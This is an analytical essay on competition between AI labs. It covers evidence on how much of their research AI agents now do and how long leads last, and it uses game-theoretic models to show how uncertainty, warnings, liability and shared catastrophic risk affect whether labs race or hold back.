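Estimates also differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the productivity gain it was observing from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as speeding up researchers' work roughly fortyfold, and guesses instead that fivefold would be enough. A lab with somewhat better research agents than its rival would gain little from them if the fortyfold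 figure is right, but even a modest advantage in agents could widen the lead if fivefold is enough.

The last reply is that ideas leak. Staff change jobs, engineers at one company guess what another has done, and spies steal files. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level stops the most determined operations by capable states. AI companies are generally thought to be at levels two to three. A rival state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the leader's capability at once, though it still needs the chips and expertise to run the model. Rendall and colleagues likewise cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

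Labs behave as though leaks matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that thought its lead was secure would have less reason to hide such details. But the redactions also show that a lab can keep some ideas secret, at least for a while.

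### How near the capability is

OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to measure how much of their research AI already does. OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports.

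The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the agents took. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and sorted them by estimated human time. It updated the method for the November comparison. The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI performs. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

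Success rates also varied widely around the average. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI put agents' unaided success at 79% for watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The hardest part to automate may be deciding what to work on. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still set the priorities. By November this was beginning to change. According to The Rundown AI, researchers credited people with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

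Anthropic's measure is broader. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude, its AI model, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised. Anthropic weighted each kind of task by the human working time it takes and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of work and the 46% is a success rate, so comparing them doesn't show which lab is ahead.

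A lead compounds only if the models improve faster, and neither figure measures how much faster they are improving. METR tried to estimate this using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

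If AI has almost doubled Anthropic's pace, the loop has at least partly begun. METR's result is also more consistent with Redwood Research's estimate than with Anthropic's, though METR did not measure how much faster each researcher worked. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding.

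When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. This could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than other labs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that the index may instead have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

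Full automation could still be close. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and the company is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

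Given these measurements, it seems unlikely that one lab will suddenly acquire automated research while the others have none. At least two labs are automating their research simultaneously, one task at a time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if capability rises this way, no single step gives a lab a decisive advantage, and a lab would need to be many steps ahead to have one.

### How long leads last

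Leads among AI labs have so far been short. Google spent much of 2023 trying to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was the highest score up to then. A year later, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also ranked these two models highest that month, with Anthropic's first and OpenAI's second.

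A gap can open quickly, though. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's scores between February and April 2026, as the company moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The scores rose by about 8 points in those two months, read by eye from a graph, and a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. A rival that was level in February and kept to the old pace would have been about four months behind by April. But whatever lead Anthropic gained then, OpenAI was in the top two by November.

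Rankings like these are less precise than they look. Epoch's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from about 151.5 to 158.4, a spread of almost seven points. Anthropic's scores were rising by 15.5 points a year before the recent acceleration, so if the two scales are comparable, that spread equals more than five months of progress. Many of the leads that companies celebrate are probably smaller than the measurement error.

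Labs further back have also kept up, including those that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3.

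One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's research without repeating it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this as one reason why catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward. How much distillation has helped followers catch up is disputed. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

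A follower can distill a model only if it has access to it, and a leading lab can use its best model internally without releasing it. According to The Rundown AI, this gives the lab a substantial competitive advantage, since its own researchers can use a new model before outsiders do. A leader that feared copying, or wanted to keep a compounding advantage, could delay release. Its rivals would then have to steal the weights, hire its staff or find the same ideas themselves. So labs may find it harder to catch up with unreleased models than they have with public ones.

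### Which losses the evidence supports

There is some evidence that falling behind loses a lab business, but it is modest. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year, against about tenfold for Anthropic. OpenAI was rapidly losing market share despite that growth. In a market growing this fast, coming second is far from ruinous. It could ruin a lab that had borrowed on the assumption that it would win, or one whose growth stopped while its costs stayed high, so the size of the loss depends partly on what the lab has already promised to spend.

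Google, Anthropic and OpenAI caught up because they kept investing. Their record shows that a lab can recover from being behind if it keeps paying for research, but it isn't evidence that a lab can recover after it stops. A lagging lab therefore has a good reason to spend heavily. It has less reason to spend everything, since a lab that can recover next year has less to fear from losing this year.

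Some evidence also suggests that a lab loses influence by falling behind, mostly if it drops out of the leading group. Labs a few months behind have still been heard, and Moonshot influences how other people build AI by giving its weights away. Data on leads can't show whether falling behind would let a careless rival do harm. That depends on how careless the rival is and whether beating it would change what it does. Short leads weaken this motive for racing, because winning only postpones the harm if the rival will have the same capability a few months later.

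Domination by a rival is the loss that could justify almost any research budget, but it has the least support in the record so far. No AI lab has yet turned a technical lead into lasting control over its rivals. But all of these leads date from a time when people did most of the research, and the argument for domination concerns what happens once AI does most of it. The danger would look much more real if one lab's lead, measured in months, kept growing after its rivals had automated their own research. Until then, a state or a founder may reasonably give domination some weight. A company that counts only its own money has much less reason to, because falling behind looks costly but usually recoverable for it.

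## Adding uncertainty about how close the rival is

A lab that suspects its rival is already racing may race too, even if it could recover from losing. It can rarely be sure what its rival is doing, because it sees the rival's released models but not its unreleased ones, its current training runs or its plans for next year. According to premise 4 of the argument, this uncertainty pushes labs towards maximum investment.

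Economists model such a situation as a Bayesian game. Each lab has a type, meaning everything relevant that it knows about itself but its rival doesn't, such as how far its research has got, what full speed would cost it and how much it fears losing. It can't see its rival's type, but it has beliefs, which assign a probability to each type the rival might be. It works out what each of those types would do and picks the option with the best average payoff. In equilibrium, every type of lab chooses this way and correctly predicts what every type of rival would do.

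### How much suspicion is enough

Suppose that racing costs a lab c more than pacing and fully protects it from falling behind. (Here c is the whole extra cost of racing, whereas in the contest it was the cost of one unit of investment.) If the lab paces while its rival races, it loses L. Let q be the probability that the rival races. Pacing then has an expected cost of qL, while racing costs c for certain, so the lab races when

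q > c/L

If c = 10, a lab with a potential loss of L = 100 will race once it thinks its rival is more than 10% likely to be racing. For a lab with L = 1,000, the threshold is 1%. But racing seldom protects a lab completely. If it only halves the chance of losing, it reduces the expected loss by qL/2 instead of qL, and the thresholds double to 20% and 2%.

Premise 4 now matters, although it did not in the prisoner's dilemma. The more a lab stands to lose, the weaker the suspicion needed to make it race. But if L is smaller than c, the threshold is above 100%, and fear alone will never make the lab race. A company that expects to catch up next year could be in that position.

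For the claim about rivals drawing near, q has to be the probability that the rival is both racing and close enough to win, since a rival racing from years behind does no damage. Suppose a lab has a threshold of 10% and thinks its rival is 50% likely to be racing. If it also thinks the rival is 10% likely to be close, and treats the two as independent, q is 5% and the lab paces. If news raises the chance of closeness to 30%, q becomes 15% and the lab races, even if the rival hasn't changed its behaviour.

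US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent used this reasoning in September 2026 when he said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The first claim puts q close to one, and the second makes L enormous. Either belief alone would nearly be enough to justify racing. With a threshold of 1%, for example, racing is the better choice even if there is a 95% chance that China would pause. Someone who holds both beliefs is very hard to talk out of racing.

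### How suspicion spreads

So far q has been a given number, but a rival has suspicions too. Suppose that each lab comes from a population with the following make-up (the figures are illustrative), and that both labs know this:

- 2% of labs always race;
- 10% race once q exceeds 1%;
- 30% race once q exceeds 10%;
- 58% race once q exceeds 35%.

With c = 10, those three thresholds correspond to losses of 1,000, 100 and about 29. A lab that thinks the matter through will reason like this:

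| Labs it expects to race | Chance that its rival races | Labs for which that chance is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Those that always race | 2% | The 10% with a threshold of 1% |
| Those and the 1% group | 12% | The 30% with a threshold of 10% |
| Those and the 10% group | 42% | The 58% with a threshold of 35% |
| All labs | 100% | |

Every lab races, even though only one in fifty wants to race whatever happens. The cascade consists of steps of reasoning, so it can finish before either lab has spent anything.

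A small change in the mix of labs would stop racing from spreading to all of them. If 7% of labs had the 1% threshold, and the other 3% belonged to the most relaxed group, racing would stop at 9% of labs. Universal racing would still be an equilibrium, because a lab that expected every other lab to race would race too, but it would no longer be the only equilibrium.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, work out when the cascade is unavoidable. Two countries decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's, and the two costs are independent. A country loses d, which corresponds to L, if only the other builds. Building alone brings a small gain, so the few types whose costs are below that gain build no matter what. For all other types, the best outcome is that neither country builds.

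Let F(c) be the share of types whose cost is c or less. An arms race is certain if

F(c)·d ≥ c

for every possible cost c. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. Dividing by d turns it into F(c) ≥ c/d, which is the earlier threshold in another form. For any type, the share of types at least as keen to build as it is must be no smaller than the suspicion it needs. So once all the keener types build, this type has a reason to build as well.

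Costs spread evenly between zero and some maximum below d meet the condition. For example, let d be 100, let costs run evenly from 0 to 80, and let building alone bring a gain of 1. Only 1.25% of types then build regardless, but after about fourteen rounds of reasoning everyone does. Making the committed builders rarer wouldn't help unless there were none at all, because with a continuous range of costs there is always a type only slightly less keen than the last one to join. (In the four-group example, by contrast, cutting the committed racers from 2% to below 1% would have been enough.)

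This is the best theoretical support for premise 4, since uncertainty creates the race. If both countries' costs were public and neither was a committed builder, restraint would be an equilibrium. No cascade can start if even one side's preferences are common knowledge. The condition also fails if each country is nearly sure of the other's cost, or if low-cost types are rare enough. Restraint is then possible as long as the gain from building alone is small.

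Baliga and Sjöström assume that every type of player would rather build the weapon than be without it when the rival has it, which is doubtful for AI labs. A lab that would lose less by falling behind than by racing would not race. If a fifth of labs were like that, suspicion could still drive the other four-fifths to race, but the claim that it drives every lab to do so would be wrong.

They also assume that building always becomes more attractive when a rival builds, which makes the two sides' choices what economists call strategic complements. Choices are strategic substitutes when one side doing more leads the other to do less, as when a laggard gives up. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that in a bargaining game between two sides, hostile moves are complements if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes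 otherwise. A lab that would respond to a racing rival by backing off breaks the chain, because it would slow down if it expected the rival to race.

### What talking can change

Labs could tell each other what they plan to do. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" if they are non-binding and don't directly affect anyone's payoff, and Baliga and Sjöström include unenforceable arms treaties in this category. Such talk seems useless at first. Every country wants the other to stay unarmed, so even an aggressive country should send the most reassuring message.

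Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still work. In their solution, countries with a high cost of building say they are doves and mean it. Countries with a very low cost also say they are doves, but then build. Countries in between announce that they are hawks. They care most about matching the other side, and accept more arms races in return for knowing what it will do. If both sides say "hawk", neither builds, because each has learned that the other isn't a committed builder. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", they hold back unless one was lying.

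The hawks' honesty protects the doves because, once the in-between countries have identified themselves, a sincere dove that hears "dove" faces either another sincere dove or, rarely, a liar. Suspicion can no longer spread through a middle group. If committed builders are rare enough, talk cuts the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

Sincere doves sometimes face a liar and lose d, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that no successful form of talk avoids this. In another equilibrium, talk keeps the peace only about half the time, and there is always an equilibrium in which nobody believes anything that is said. Talk also had mixed results in their historical examples. Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913 failed to stop the race with Germany. Hitler signed a naval accord in 1935 that he didn't intend to respect. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and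 later reached arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the three kinds of country but don't test the model, because we can sort countries into doves, liars and hawks only after seeing what they did.

For AI labs, the main limitation is that talk helps in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. If moving first brings a large enough advantage, a lab will race even when it trusts its rival's promise to pace, since that promise only gives it a chance to get ahead. If the first lab to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead, pledges are likely to achieve little unless rivals can verify them. Talk may help if the race is instead a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024).

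### Knowing how strong the rival is

Besides talking about their intentions, labs may learn about each other's capabilities, and the formal literature on AI races began with a warning about that. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a random capability between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

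A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. For two teams with e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

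| Highest possible capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk decreases down each column because a higher µ makes skill matter more than cutting corners. It never decreases from left to right, a pattern Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information".

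When both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, or at 1 if that is lower. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival would gain by taking a bigger risk and overtaking it. When teams know only their own capabilities, strong teams are careful and weak ones take big risks, but a weak team wins only against an even weaker one. If µ is large, it is rarer for both teams to be weak than for the two to be close together.

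Here premise 4 is backwards. Teams behave most dangerously when they can see that a rival is close. They are more careful when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting a corner would win the race. At low enmity, knowing less is sometimes more dangerous. With e at one-half and µ at 1, the risk is 42% when both capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own, though it is still lowest when teams know neither. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to knowing neither, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs that measure how much of their own research AI performs now know somewhat more.

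The curse also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 88% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the model reduces to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

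Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that states that know nothing, even about themselves, run no more risk than states that know only their own capability. But whether making capabilities public adds to the danger depends on m. In the example they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and safer when m is below 6. As m falls, small leads count for less, so states that know they are close gain less by cutting corners and quickly become more careful. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability adjusts more slowly.

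A state's response to learning that its rival is strong therefore depends on the gap between them. If the gap is wide, cutting corners won't close it, so the weaker state competes less or concedes. If the gap is narrow, both sides take risks. A weak state that never learns how far behind it is may keep taking risks when it would otherwise have given up.

The cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer fit this only in part. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, launched a satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues predict this kind of response when the gap is narrow and everyone can see it. They attribute the build-up of long-range missiles to hidden capabilities. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet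 Union was far ahead. When Washington discovered its mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But by 1965 the American total was above 1,000, so most of the build-up came after the uncertainty had gone.

For AI, a great deal depends on how decisive small leads are. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search a wide range of ideas for one that works. If AI progress comes mainly from running known methods on more chips, a lab that is slightly ahead will probably stay ahead, and publishing everyone's position could set off a scramble between the leaders. If it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, openness looks safer. They also expect races to become more decisive as they near the end, so the same disclosure could calm labs early on and alarm them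 later. (Slow detection and doubts about a rival's rationality complicate this further once labs can respond to each other over time.)

Both models hold budgets fixed, so they apply only indirectly to a lab's spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to raise its military budget much. They add that if states could choose how much to spend, some might do best to stay out of the race.

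### When a warning looks like a move in the race

Labs also learn about each other from warnings of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two labs, each with a private system for detecting signs of an approaching catastrophe. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The lab that receives this evidence may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

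In the model, both labs can fall into a trap where they require too high a level of risk before they act, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. A lab can also undermine trust in whatever the two labs share by disclosing only its most alarming evidence. A warning is most credible when the recipient is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. In practice, that recipient is probably a lab of similar capability, which is also the competitor with the most to gain from ignoring the warning.

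A rival may speed up even if it believes another lab's safety warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can prove it has found a dangerous capability and a competitor that then decides whether to bring forward its next research investment. This is closer to the original claim than the models of safety are, because the competitor chooses when to invest. Proof of danger makes rushing look riskier, but it is also evidence that the sender has pulled ahead, because advanced labs find such dangers more often.

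In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs that find the danger are advanced, and the competitor gains by accelerating if it thinks the chance that the lab is advanced is above 60%. Advanced labs have more to lose if a competitor chases them, so only 18% of them issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The competitor takes this into account when it sees a warning, lowers its estimate to exactly 60%, and accelerates after about 61% of warnings. If labs can also report privately to the people who fix the danger, the share of warnings followed by acceleration falls to about 8%.

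Ding's main illustration is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic said the unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding accepts that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that OpenAI responds to news of progress. It reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but that was a single project and falls well short of a lab investing up to its cap.

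Ding's result also depends on the competitor still being able to catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, the same warning would discourage the competitor from investing.

### When doubt raises investment and when it lowers it

The cascade depends heavily on labs having only two options. In the simple contest between equal labs, where a lab can invest any amount, suspicion hardly spreads. With a stake of 200, a lab that expects its rival to invest 50 also invests 50. If it comes to suspect that the rival will invest 60, its best response falls slightly, to 49.5. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It studies a different contest function, with private costs, and finds that average effort depends only on the mean and variance of those costs. A few fanatical racers would change the mean and variance a little, but they couldn't push every other lab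 to race as they do in an all-or-nothing game.

Doubt about a rival's budget can even reduce investment. Suppose the lab thinks its rival is equally likely to invest 10 or 90. The average is still 50, but the lab's best response falls to about 37, because extra money changes the result most when the two labs are evenly matched, and here they never are. Doubt has the opposite effect on a lab that would otherwise have given up. If the rival were certain to invest 200, the lab would invest nothing. If the rival is equally likely to invest 50 or 350, the average is again 200, but the lab invests about 31 in the hope that it faces the weaker opponent. When the stake is high enough, the lab invests as much as it can despite the doubt. With a stake of 400, a lab with a cap of 50 invests the full 50 against a rival that might invest 10 or 90.

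Uncertainty about how close the rival is to finishing has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a lab with 24 months of work left had to spend an extra 50 to work at full speed. Full speed is worth 93 to that lab if the rival's mean arrival time is 12 months, but only 7 if it is 3 months and 40 if it is 100 months. The lab would therefore not pay for full speed if it knew the mean was 3 months, or if it knew the mean was 100.

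Now suppose the lab isn't sure how close its rival is. If it thinks the rival is probably at 100 months, but sees a one-in-five chance that it is at 12, full speed is worth about 51 on average, and the lab races. If it thinks 3 months and 12 months are equally likely, full speed is worth almost exactly what it costs. So a lab that is far ahead may race because it can't rule out a close rival, and a lab that has already lost may keep going because it can't be sure of that. But uncertainty can also slow a lab down. A lab that would race if it knew its rival was at 12 months will hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely to be at 3.

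Uncertainty strengthens the case for maximum investment mainly for labs that would slow down if they knew the size of the gap. It can also strengthen the case for well-matched labs if they face something close to a yes-or-no choice about racing and fear a loss many times larger than the cost of racing. Otherwise, well-matched labs have the most reason to race when each can see that the other is close. The leading AI companies have lately been within months of each other, so secrecy probably does more to keep the labs behind them spending than to push the leaders to maximum investment.

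## Adding the danger that the technology harms everyone

So far, losing the race has been the only disaster considered. But the AI system could also escape human control, which might ruin the lab that built it, the lab that came second and everyone else. A lab decides whether to race by comparing what happens if it races with what happens if it holds back. If this shared disaster is equally likely either way, it doesn't affect the comparison, however terrible it is, so it gives the lab no reason to slow down.

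### When the danger drops out of the decision

David Tan builds a model around this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players, states in his account, can each deploy AGI. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are

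Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following, and as long as S is below one-half, leading is better when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the disaster doesn't appear in this condition. It does affect whether deployment is worthwhile at all, because the leader's own payoff is positive only when

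V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects a loss. Suppose, for illustration, that I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the follower gets none of V. Leading beats following once V is above 12.5, but it has a positive payoff only above 37.5. If V is 25, the leader expects −10 and the follower −20, so each wants to go first. Raising D to 1,000 would not prevent any deployments, because the first threshold would still be 12.5, but it would widen the suicide region by raising the second threshold to 262.5.

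This comparison leaves out the case where neither player deploys. In the example, both would then get zero, which is better than −10, so a player would wait if it were sure that its rival would too. Tan says that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Without that assumption, the same numbers give a coordination game.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to go first. If it believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, letting the rival lead adds 10 to its expected loss. That equals the cost of deploying, so it will try to go first whenever the system has any positive value. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people most afraid of a disaster may race hardest if they all trust themselves more than each other.

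Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, wouldn't slow the race by itself, because it would raise the players' estimate of D, which cancels out. But it would probably also lower their estimate of π, which doesn't cancel out. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example, the value needed to make leading attractive would double to 25. So a warning shot could restrain labs if they took it as evidence about their own systems.

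### Liability and prize-sharing

The shared loss cancels out because leader and follower suffer it equally. Tan's first remedy is a penalty that only the leader pays. The leader would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

To set the penalty, Tan imagines a planner who cares about both players and so counts D twice. In the example, this planner would deploy only if V exceeded 62.5. A penalty of 2D, or 200, raises the leader's threshold to 62.5 too. Tan accepts that no one could post twice the cost of global ruin, and he recommends the method mainly for severe but survivable accidents. He notes that a smaller penalty would still delay deployment.

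His figure may be too high for the scheme he describes. In his formula, a developer pays the penalty only if its system turns out to be unsafe, but under the scheme, a developer that deploys without certification loses the deposit whether or not anything goes wrong. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 40 is enough in the example.

Even an affordable penalty might not deter a lab that cares most about winning. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition gives AI companies good reason to prevent many kinds of accident, partly because safety overlaps with product quality, but that they neglect research into catastrophic risks. It treats the companies' leaders as basically rational and believing that winning the race means deciding humanity's fate. As Tan acknowledges, someone who believes that may think winning is worth losing a deposit.

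Tan's second remedy, prize-sharing, makes losing less frightening. If the follower is guaranteed 40% of the value in the example, leading becomes attractive only above 62.5, the planner's threshold. With an equal split, nobody wants to lead, because the leader alone bears the cost of deployment. The share needed rises with the size of the disaster but never reaches half, and at a D of 1,000 it is about 49%.

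A promise to share the prize only helps if the winner keeps it after winning. Tan suggests a windfall clause, which he imagines as a treaty committing the parties in advance to share the profits of AGI. But he sets the follower's share near zero because he expects the winner to dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could refuse to pay. Such a promise is more credible between companies that would still have to obey a court after one of them won.

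### When the danger restrains both sides

Abraham and colleagues at RAND ask whether two countries would start such a race. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If both make the same choice, each has a one-half chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c.

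When the rival stays at baseline, accelerating brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if the gain is smaller than c. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that the gain is 16. Here is what one country can expect at two illustrative costs:

| Shared cost (c) | Both stay at baseline | It alone accelerates | Its rival alone accelerates | Both accelerate |
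|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

If the harm is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but if it is 30, each wants to match the other. Shared danger can therefore restrain both sides, which seems to contradict Tan.

The two results fit together once a country has to guess what its rival will do. If p is the probability that the rival stays at baseline, RAND's payoffs imply that a country should also stay there when

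p × c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The shared cost counts only in proportion to p, the chance that the rival holds back, because one country accelerating is enough to cause all of it. At a cost of 30, p has to be above 53% for holding back to be the better choice. If a country is certain that its rival will accelerate, p is zero, the shared cost no longer affects its decision, and Tan's result follows. The main difference between the models is therefore whether the race has already begun.

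They also make different assumptions about the value of second place. In the first row of the table, raising B from 20 to 60 cuts the gain from accelerating to 8. That is less than the cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Tan's assumption that second place is nearly worthless may suit a war between states, but AI companies that have fallen behind have so far usually been able to recover.

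In another version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Each country chooses one speed for the whole race. At a cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as baseline development earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, baseline development has to earn at least 6 more per round, so restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

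Companies may face the opposite case, because faster development also gives them better products to sell in the meantime. At a cost of 30, restraint can last even if accelerating earns more each round, as long as the extra earnings stay below about 1.6 when the chance of AGI is 10% per round, or are no higher than 14 when it is 50%. Restraint gets easier here as AGI gets closer, because the shared danger matters more and the interim profits matter less.

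### Whether one lab's restraint lowers the danger

In RAND's model, a second country accelerating adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change their results. Suppose instead that each country that accelerates adds half of c. If c is 40, a country that accelerates adds 20 to its own expected losses for a gain of 16, so it does better to hold back even if its rival races, and it no longer needs to trust its rival to hold back too.

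*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also allows one side's restraint to help, because the danger depends on how careful the winner was. Each state either pauses and is safe if it wins, or races and has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these results:

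| Winner's advantage (W) | Technological uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Both pause, even against a racing rival, if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values of C, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a given gain in speed less decisive, which favours a pause. In the first row, a state would pause even if the other did not, provided a catastrophe were at least nine times as bad as a safe win is good. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction might well consider a catastrophe even worse than that.

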